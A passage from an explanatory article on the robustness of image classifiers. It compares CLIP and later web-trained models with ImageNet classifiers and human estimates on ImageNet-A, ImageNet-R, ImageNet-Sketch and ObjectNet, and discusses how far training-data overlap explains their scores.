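| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

A standard model should lie close to the line, so the differences are roughly CLIP's effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found that a ResNet-101 with this ImageNet accuracy was within 0.1 points of the line for ImageNetV2. Among the models they tested that were at least as accurate as a ResNet-50, the largest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about 2 points, compared with almost 6 for CLIP.

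CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, but those two sets have only 200 classes to choose from, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet. The higher scores therefore don't show that paintings are easier for CLIP to classify than photographs.

CLIP's makers then fitted a new classifier to its features using ImageNet's training images, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, which follows ImageNet's collection procedure. But it fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

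These losses are small, and the adapted model was still far more accurate than the ResNet-101 on all four sets. Yet the CLIP paper reports that, averaged over seven shifted sets, the model's advantage in effective robustness had almost disappeared, because the line predicts much higher shifted accuracy for a model with 85% on ImageNet than for one with 76%. Accuracy measures how often CLIP recognises a drawing, while effective robustness measures whether it does better on drawings than its ImageNet score would suggest.

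Training the classifier on less ImageNet data had a similar effect. With only 16 labelled images per class, it matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate on the shifted sets.

OpenAI likens ImageNet classifiers to a student who passes an exam by studying only the questions from past years. The results fit this, since nearly all of the gain from training on ImageNet was on ImageNet itself and its close copy. But OpenAI also notes that CLIP differs from ImageNet classifiers in the size and variety of its training data and in its use of language, so comparing them does not show that training on ImageNet's labels makes a model less robust.

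The measure also uses ImageNet as the familiar test, but zero-shot CLIP has not trained on ImageNet's labels. Some of the 9.2 points may have come from learning ImageNet's labelling habits, including the mistaken ones that Volkov and colleagues found. If so, CLIP's zero-shot ImageNet score understates how well it recognises objects, the line predicts scores that are too low on the shifted sets, and CLIP's effective robustness is overestimated.

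### Scores on the four sets since 2019

The table shows the top-1 accuracy of the ResNet-101 and of successively better models. ALIGN, LiT, BASIC and CoCa are Google models that were trained at least partly on captioned web images. *CoCa* (2022) gives results for all four. The figure for the last model comes from *Perception Encoder* (2025) and is for a development version.

| Model | Year | Type of test | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
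|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | before 2019 | trained on ImageNet | 2.7% | 37.7% | 25.2% | 32.6% |
| EfficientNet with adversarial examples | 2020 | trained on ImageNet | 44.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| CLIP | 2021 | zero-shot | 77.1% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 72.3% |
| ALIGN | 2021 | zero-shot | 75.8% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 72.2% |
| LiT | 2021 | zero-shot | 79.4% | 93.9% | – | 81.1% |
| BASIC | 2021 | zero-shot | 85.6% | 95.7% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
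| CoCa | 2022 | zero-shot | 90.2% | 96.5% | 77.6% | 82.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | zero-shot | – | – | – | 87.5% |
| People (rough estimates) | 2019 | naming | about 90% | none | none | about 95% |

The models all pick one class from a list. The human figures come from small informal tests with different instructions, so they are only a rough guide. The wording of the list also affects comparisons between models. CLIP scored 2.3 points higher on ObjectNet with ObjectNet's own class names than with ImageNet's.

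Part of the rise reflects better classification in general, since CoCa's ImageNet accuracy was 86.3%, ten points above the ResNet-101's. A rough calculation, which is not in the CoCa paper, shows how much this could explain. Assume that the line passes through the ResNet-101's scores and that a is 1. The line then predicts the following for a standard model as accurate on ImageNet as CoCa:

| | ResNet-101 | Predicted at 86.3% on ImageNet | CoCa |
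|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 49% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 40% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 54% | 96.5% |

On this estimate, general improvement accounts for about 16 of the 50 points gained on ObjectNet, and the other 34 are effective robustness. With a steeper line (a = 1.5), the prediction for ObjectNet is 57%, which leaves about 25 points of effective robustness. The most accurate ImageNet-only models that Taori and colleagues tested scored about 85% on ImageNet, so the line is an extrapolation for later models. The calculation excludes ImageNet-A because of the bend.

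A model's effective robustness can also differ between test sets. CoCa-Base, the smallest version of CoCa, was 6.4 points more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet and 11.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch. But it scored slightly lower than CLIP on ImageNet-A (76.4%) and on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects in odd poses (71.6%).

ImageNet-Sketch is the most directly comparable to ImageNet because both have the same 1,000 classes. From ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy fell by 51.0 percentage points for the ResNet-101, 16.0 for CLIP and 8.7 for CoCa.

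Some zero-shot models are less independent of ImageNet than others. Half of CoCa's training images came from JFT, a private Google collection that *Perception Encoder* describes as "likely tuned for ImageNet". *SigLIP 2* (2025) makes a similar point about DFN, whose makers chose training images using a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet may have influenced which images such models trained on, even though they did not train on its labelled images in the usual way.

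Scores also differ widely between versions of the same model. A smaller CLIP used in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 66.7% on ImageNet, 47.9% on ImageNet-A, 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. Its ImageNet-A score is 29 points below that of the best CLIP, although the two models are less than 10 points apart on ImageNet.

Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 methods of test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts its predictions using unlabeled test images. TPS, which shifts the stored text description of each class, raised the small CLIP's accuracy to 58.4% on ImageNet-A and 79.3% on ImageNet-R. Another method, OnZeta, gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet (71.1%) and ImageNet-Sketch (52.1%) but added less than a point on ImageNet-A. None of the methods made the small CLIP nearly as accurate as the best CLIP.

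### The models of 2025

Perception Encoder, a model from Meta, was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and then on 22 million videos. Its zero-shot accuracy averaged 86.6% over ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and the four test sets discussed here, less than a point above the 85.7% that CoCa had averaged three years earlier. Its development version beat CoCa by 4.8 points on ObjectNet, which by itself would raise the six-set average by 0.8 points. If the final version did about as well on ObjectNet, the average over the other five sets can hardly have changed.

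Some of the ObjectNet gain came from the videos. In a test on the development version, training on video frames raised ObjectNet accuracy from 85.8% to 87.5%, but ImageNet accuracy only from 83.3% to 83.7%. With a = 1, a 0.4-point gain on ImageNet would predict a gain of less than half a point on ObjectNet. Heavily cropping the training images, mirroring them, and varying their brightness and colour had earlier added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

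*SigLIP 2* reports that its model, also trained on captioned images, beat other openly available models on ObjectNet and ImageNet.

Other recent models learn from images without captions or labels, and cannot assign class names until someone trains a classifier on their features. *DINOv2* (2023) and *DINOv3* (2025) both train this classifier on ImageNet's labelled training images, leaving the features unchanged. Their scores therefore involve more ImageNet training than zero-shot scores but less than fully fine-tuned ones, and are not directly comparable with the zero-shot figures in the table.

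*DINOv2* shows that training without labels does not make a model robust if it trains only on ImageNet's pictures. Two such models, MAE and DINO, scored 34.4% and 37.0% on ImageNet-R, no better than the ResNet-101. The largest DINOv2 model was trained on a broader collection of 142 million images. It beat iBOT, an earlier model also trained without labels, by 22 to 30 points on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

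DINOv3 gained another 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. With the same kind of fitted classifier, it scored close behind Perception Encoder and ahead of SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and roughly matched both on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A model can therefore score high on these sets without training on captions.

### Comparison with the human estimates

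Models reached the human estimate of about 90% on ImageNet-A in May 2022, when CoCa scored 90.2%. That estimate is too rough to show whether CoCa or people do better. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 5.8% of the labels are wrong, so a model that recognised every object would score only about 94%. This leaves too small a range for ImageNet-A to measure much further progress.

On ObjectNet, the score of 87.5% is still 7.5 points below the human estimate, and wrong labels probably explain only about 2 of those points. But the people tested for that estimate could mention several objects in a scene, while the model had to choose one class. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to show people the whole photographs without a time limit and give them the same 113 names as the model.

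Nobody appears to have published a human score for the whole of ImageNet-R. CoCa, a model from 2022, scored 96.5% on its pictures, which include paintings, toys and tattoos. That is higher than the 92.1% that ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, scored on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. An estimated 1.5% or more of ImageNet-R's labels are wrong, so CoCa's true error rate may be only about 2%.

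ImageNet-Sketch has the lowest scores of the four. CoCa got 22.4% of the drawings wrong, and the estimated label mistakes could account for about a quarter of these errors. People did well on these drawings when choosing from 16 broad categories, but they would not necessarily do better than CoCa on the full list, which includes about 120 breeds of dog.

In a test reported in the CLIP paper, five people sorted 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds without looking anything up. They averaged 54%, and 76% after seeing one example of each breed, while zero-shot CLIP scored 93.5%. An untrained person might therefore struggle with the breeds in ImageNet-Sketch and score below CoCa, even if they could tell a dog from a cat in every drawing.

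### General multimodal models

General multimodal models, such as GPT and Gemini, answer in words, so a tester has to offer them a list of options or decide which written answers count as correct. Either choice affects the score. Gemini 1.5 Flash identified 97.7% of objects in unusual poses when it had two names to choose from, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy with 113 or 1,000 names.

In the 2026 relabelling study by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer for 11,916 of 18,574 ObjectNet photographs, and about 91% of those answers matched the label. Each model was therefore right on at least 58% of the whole set, and may also have been right on many of the photographs where they disagreed.

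Other tests measure robustness to altered images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths, to the pictures in two multiple-choice tests. It covered 11 openly available models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. The nine models in the main comparison scored between 85% and 91% on the unaltered pictures in MMBench, a general test of visual understanding.

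Most mild alterations lowered these models' scores by a point or less, but a few lowered them much more. The worst alteration for each model reduced its score by 26 to 34 points. Weak glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at full strength.

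The result for upside-down pictures is similar to classifiers' difficulty with turned objects, but it is weaker evidence about recognition. Turning a picture upside down also changes the answers to questions about what is above or below something, and it makes writing harder to read.

The multiple-choice format also makes scores higher than they would be in a naming task. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures, the nine models still answered 38% to 45% of the MMBench questions correctly. A score of 60% on such a test can therefore reflect much weaker vision than 60% on ImageNet-Sketch, where a random guess is right one time in a thousand.

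## Whether the test images are still unfamiliar to web-trained models

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R no longer test how models trained on the web handle unfamiliar images, because the web is full of drawings, cartoons and other renditions. When researchers trained a version of CLIP on photographs alone, it averaged 18% on renditions, compared with about 40% for versions also trained on renditions. Leaving renditions out of the training set hardly affects accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Whether their images are still unfamiliar is harder to judge, because nobody appears to have trained a comparable model without pictures of objects in odd poses.

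### Unfamiliar to which model

A test set is shifted only relative to the data a model trained on. Drawings are new to a model trained only on photographs, but not to one trained on hundreds of millions of web images. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, makes the point more generally that what counts as unfamiliar data depends on the model, and that the boundary is poorly defined for models trained on the open web.

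Suppose that a web-trained model correctly labels a drawing of a hen from ImageNet-Sketch. Its training set could have helped in three ways:

- It contained the same drawing.
- It contained a close match, such as a cropped copy or a very similar drawing of a hen.
- It contained no similar hen, but many drawings of other things.

If a web-trained model saw the same drawing in training, it may mostly be recalling the answer. If it trained only on other drawings, it still had to recognise a new one, as people do. But its success then doesn't show how well it would handle a medium it had never seen, which is what ImageNet-Sketch tests in an ImageNet classifier.

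### The Instagram result

Hendrycks and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, in the paper that introduced ImageNet-R. They tested a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on about a billion Instagram images, labelled by hashtag, and then trained on ImageNet. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same network without the Instagram images. This 33-point reduction was about three times what their best data augmentation had achieved for a ResNet-50.

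Instagram users post a lot of art, and Hendrycks and colleagues had no reason to think that anyone had removed it from the training images. They wrote that they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for the Instagram-trained model without examining those images. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, by contrast, lowered a ResNet-50's error by only about one percentage point. This suggests that the kind of image mattered more than the number, although the two comparisons used different networks and the Instagram collection was about 70 times larger.

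### What makes CLIP robust

CLIP's high scores on all four sets raised the same question, with more possible answers. CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in the number and variety of its training images, its use of captions during training and written class descriptions during testing, and its contrastive training, which matches images to captions. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

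"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of captions by training two models of the same design on the same images, one with captions, as CLIP does, and the other with class labels. The images were 463,622 ImageNet training photographs from Flickr, and the captions were their original titles, descriptions and tags. Both models did about as well on unfamiliar images as their ImageNet accuracy predicted, so captions alone had not added effective robustness, and both had far less of it than OpenAI's CLIP.

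The second experiment kept the varied images and removed most of the language. It used about 15 million captioned Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on the images and captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. The researchers also took a network that had learned features from the same images without text, and trained it further on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

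The other explanations also failed. Changing the wording of the class descriptions raised effective robustness only when it lowered ImageNet accuracy. Contrastive training on ImageNet's images produced little or no effective robustness. The results of Taori and colleagues had already ruled out the number of training images as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that effective robustness came almost entirely from the choice of training images, and that captions help mainly because they let researchers use varied images without labelling them by hand.

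These experiments covered ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but some of the comparisons omit ImageNet-A because of the bend in its results. The models were also weak. The one trained on ImageNet's photographs and captions recognised only 2.7% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, so a benefit from language would be hard to detect on that set. The experiments also don't show why the images help. More varied photographs might teach a model to recognise objects in any medium, or the collection might include the media in the tests.

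### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined whether copies and close matches explain the scores. OpenAI's training images are private, so they used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They measured how similar two images were by comparing the features a CLIP model extracts from them.

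About 3% of ImageNet-Sketch's drawings had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, a category that includes exact copies. A model trained on LAION-400M classified up to 69% of the duplicated drawings correctly, compared with 35% of the drawings that were least like anything in the collection. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how little the duplicates can matter. If the model had done as badly on them as on the least familiar drawings, its overall accuracy would have fallen by only

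0.031 × (69 − 35) ≈ 1 percentage point.

Close matches are far more common than duplicates. LAION-400M contained a more similar image than ImageNet's training set did for 98% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, 88% of the pictures in ImageNet-R, 63% of those in ObjectNet and 47% of those in ImageNet-A.

The researchers therefore removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. They began with about 200 million LAION images, after discarding repeats, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image they found the most similar ImageNet training image, and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. The remaining collection was still more than 100 times the size of ImageNet, but it had no closer matches to the test set than ImageNet did. They did this separately for each set:

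| | Test images with near duplicates in LAION-400M | Training images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 0 of 18,574 | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 5 of 7,500 | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 297 of 30,000 | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 of 50,889 | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |

The largest loss was only 5.4 points, on ImageNet-Sketch. An ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on the drawings, so the retrained CLIP was still about 30 points ahead. Close matches evidently help, but they explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

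The result for ObjectNet is what the dataset's makers intended when they commissioned new photographs and banned training on them. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the experiment has a limitation that Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged. For a test drawing of a dog, they deleted similar drawings of dogs from the training set but left drawings of other animals and objects, so CLIP could still learn from those what drawings are like.

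### Training on photographs alone

Most of the same team filled that gap a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes sample contamination, where the training set contains duplicates of the test images, from domain contamination, where it contains other images in the same style.

To remove a whole style, the researchers first defined a picture as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were simplified or flat. Ambiguous cases, such as collages, went into a third category. One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, and the team used most of these labels to train programs that sorted the rest of the images. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images, or about 16 million, were renditions, and the true share was probably nearer 14%. In ImageNet's training set, the share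 was between 0.4% and 1.2%. At least 11 million renditions remained in the collection from which the 2023 experiment had removed the close matches for every test set.

The researchers kept only the images that the programs could classify with high confidence, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They trained small CLIP models on training sets of several sizes, made up of photographs alone, mixtures of photographs and renditions, or random samples of LAION images. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as ordinary photographs in ImageNet-R. The table compares models trained on 57 million images each.

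| Training images (57 million) | Average accuracy on photographs | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions. The model trained only on photographs was slightly better than the others on photographs, so it had not simply learned less about the objects. On most sets of renditions, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on equally large random samples, and this ratio was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million.

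The averages for renditions cover seven test sets, and only two of them, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, are discussed here. But on both, the photograph-only model's effective robustness was much closer to an ImageNet classifier's than to that of a CLIP model trained on renditions. Most of CLIP's special advantage on drawings and paintings therefore seems to come from training on such images. This settles much of what Fang and colleagues left open, at least for these two sets.

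Some ability did carry over from photographs. The 17.8% accuracy is far above guessing, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. However, the researchers did not check whether the photographs and the renditions showed the same objects equally often. If LAION has few photographs of some classes but many drawings of them, removing the drawings also leaves the model with few examples from which to learn those classes.

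Effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A hardly changed between these training sets. This is expected because both test sets consist almost entirely of photographs, but it means the experiment did not test whether they are unfamiliar to web-trained models. A matching experiment for ObjectNet would remove from LAION every photograph of an object in an odd pose or place, such as an overturned chair or a plate in a bedroom. For ImageNet-A it is unclear what to remove, because its photographs have no common style or subject. The web may well contain many objects in odd poses, so CLIP's gains on ObjectNet could also come partly from familiarity.

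### Drawings of other objects

A person who has seen drawings of cats can presumably recognise a drawing of a dog the first time they see one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether CLIP can do the same. They trained CLIP models mostly on photographs and added chosen styles and classes from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches and other pictures. They then tested each model on sketches of the same group of classes.

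| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes not in DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on paintings, clip art and other styles raised the model's accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even though it had never trained on a sketch from DomainNet. So a model can transfer some of what it learns from one medium to another. But training on sketches of the tested classes added another 14 points.

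Training on sketches of other DomainNet classes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, labelling any new sketch as one of the few classes it had seen as sketches in training. Those classes were among the possible answers in the test, so a sketch of a dog could be mislabelled as one of them. To check this, the researchers replaced the added sketches with ImageNet-Sketch drawings of classes that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

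The models were much smaller than those in general use, and the test images came from DomainNet, not from any of the four sets. Within those limits, the results suggest that CLIP can partly combine what it has learned about dogs with what it has learned about sketches, but does better if it was trained on sketches of dogs. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust as the researchers added styles to the training images, but CLIP stayed ahead of them. These results fit the view that the training images matter most, though CLIP's training method may matter more than Fang and colleagues had found.

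### Distortions made for web-trained models

Researchers can replace a test set that has become familiar with a new one. *LAION-C* does this for an older test of blur, noise and similar distortions, which are common on the web, but not for any of the four sets. It applies six distortions, chosen because they seemed unlikely to occur even in LAION, to ImageNet validation photographs at five strengths each. For example, the mosaic distortion replaces each tile of a photograph with another picture of similar colour, and the sticker distortion scatters small pieces of other photographs over the image.

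Nineteen people took part in a laboratory experiment with 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. The table compares them with the model with the highest average, a large vision transformer from the EVA family.

| Distortion | Best model overall | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
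| Bent vertical lines | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Digital glitches | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

The EVA model scored far higher than the best person on three distortions and lower on the other three, though only slightly lower on the vertical lines. GPT-4o averaged 54.1%, close to the best human result, and newer general-purpose models have replaced it. Each participant seems to have seen only two distortions, so the best person's average probably combines the scores of several people.

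Some evidence supports the claim that the distortions were new to the models. By the Fréchet Inception Distance, which the ImageNet-A paper also used, LAION-C is much further from LAION than the older distortions are (about 70 compared with 40). Also, when the researchers trained one web-trained model on examples of the distortions, its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. It would have improved less if such pictures had already been common in its training set.

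The models' lead on covered objects may not reflect better object recognition. At full strength, the stickers hid about 92% of the object, and the researchers suspect that the models used the background that was still visible. They also suggest that some models did well because their training included predicting hidden parts of images. If so, covered objects were somewhat familiar to those models, even if the stickers were new. The models' errors were still only moderately consistent with people's, as in earlier tests.

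The success of web-trained models on LAION-C is evidence that they can handle some distortions they haven't trained on. But LAION-C consists of photographs distorted by software, so it is weak evidence of how the models would handle a new artistic medium. The CLIP model trained only on photographs is a better test of that, and it did poorly.

### Whether a photograph-only model is a fair opponent

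People have had practice at recognising objects in many forms, because they grow up with picture books, cartoons and toys, and they see chairs tipped over and cups from below. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that ImageNet's training set contains only about 5,000 to 15,000 renditions among 1.28 million images. A classifier could in principle learn in the same way as people and still fail on drawings because it has seen so few. This is a reason to doubt the first premise of the case against the human-level claim, that a system that recognises objects as people do should succeed wherever people do.

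The experiments with CLIP strengthen this objection. The same network was more than twice as accurate on renditions when its training images included renditions, even though the training method and the number of images were the same. At least some of the gap between people and ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch must therefore come from experience with such images, rather than from a fixed difference in how they recognise objects.

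One reply is that the 2015 claim was about performance, regardless of how the classifier or the person had acquired it. A lack of drawings in its training data explains why an ImageNet classifier fails on drawings, but doesn't make its ImageNet score better evidence of general ability. The objection matters more for the stronger claim that classifiers and people recognise objects by different means. To support that claim, researchers would have to compare people and models with similar experience.

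Another reply is that people may need little practice with pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which chimpanzees recognised shapes in line drawings. Chimpanzees see far fewer drawings than people do, although those in research centres may have seen many pictures. Studies of children are more relevant. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) compared children with adults and neural networks to test whether people cope with distorted images only because of their long visual experience. They concluded that children are "like small adults but unlike big deep neural networks". If children are already robust, a lifetime of practice can't explain why adults are. But the study used distorted photographs, not drawings, and children old enough to take part have usually seen plenty of pictures.

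Other research suggests that some of the ability develops with age. According to studies cited in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, children rely on local features until 18 to 24 months, when they begin to recognise objects by their overall shape. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* reports that children aged four and five had trouble with two-tone images, which reduce a scene to patches of black and white and which adults can learn to recognise objects in. When asked to find a hat, many of the children pointed to a hat-like outline in the wrong place. They often succeeded when the outlines were clear, as they are in most line drawings, so they may not have the same difficulty with simple drawings. None of these studies separates the effect of practice with pictures from that of general development.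 Studying people who had grown up with very few pictures would be a more direct test.

The objection also applies unevenly to the four sets. It is strongest for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where the medium was almost absent from training. It applies somewhat to ObjectNet, because people handle household objects and see them from every side, while ImageNet classifiers are trained mostly on typical views. It is weakest for ImageNet-A, which consists of ordinary photographs, though the selection objection applies there.

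Web-trained models have probably seen more drawings than people have. Someone who looked at 100 drawings a day for 20 years would see about 730,000, whereas the reduced LAION collection alone has at least 16 million renditions. If practice with drawings gives people an unfair advantage over an ImageNet classifier, CLIP has the same kind of advantage over people.

Using images that are new to everyone would avoid both problems. LAION-C comes close, since its participants had no more practice with the distortions than the models did. The average person scored 47.0%, while the convolutional networks listed with only ImageNet training scored between 19% and 33%. Unequal practice with the test's distortions can't explain that gap. The choice of distortions still affects its size, because LAION-C set their strengths so that either people or a particular vision transformer could only guess at the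 highest level. A laboratory test also can't remove people's years of experience with partly hidden or badly lit objects.
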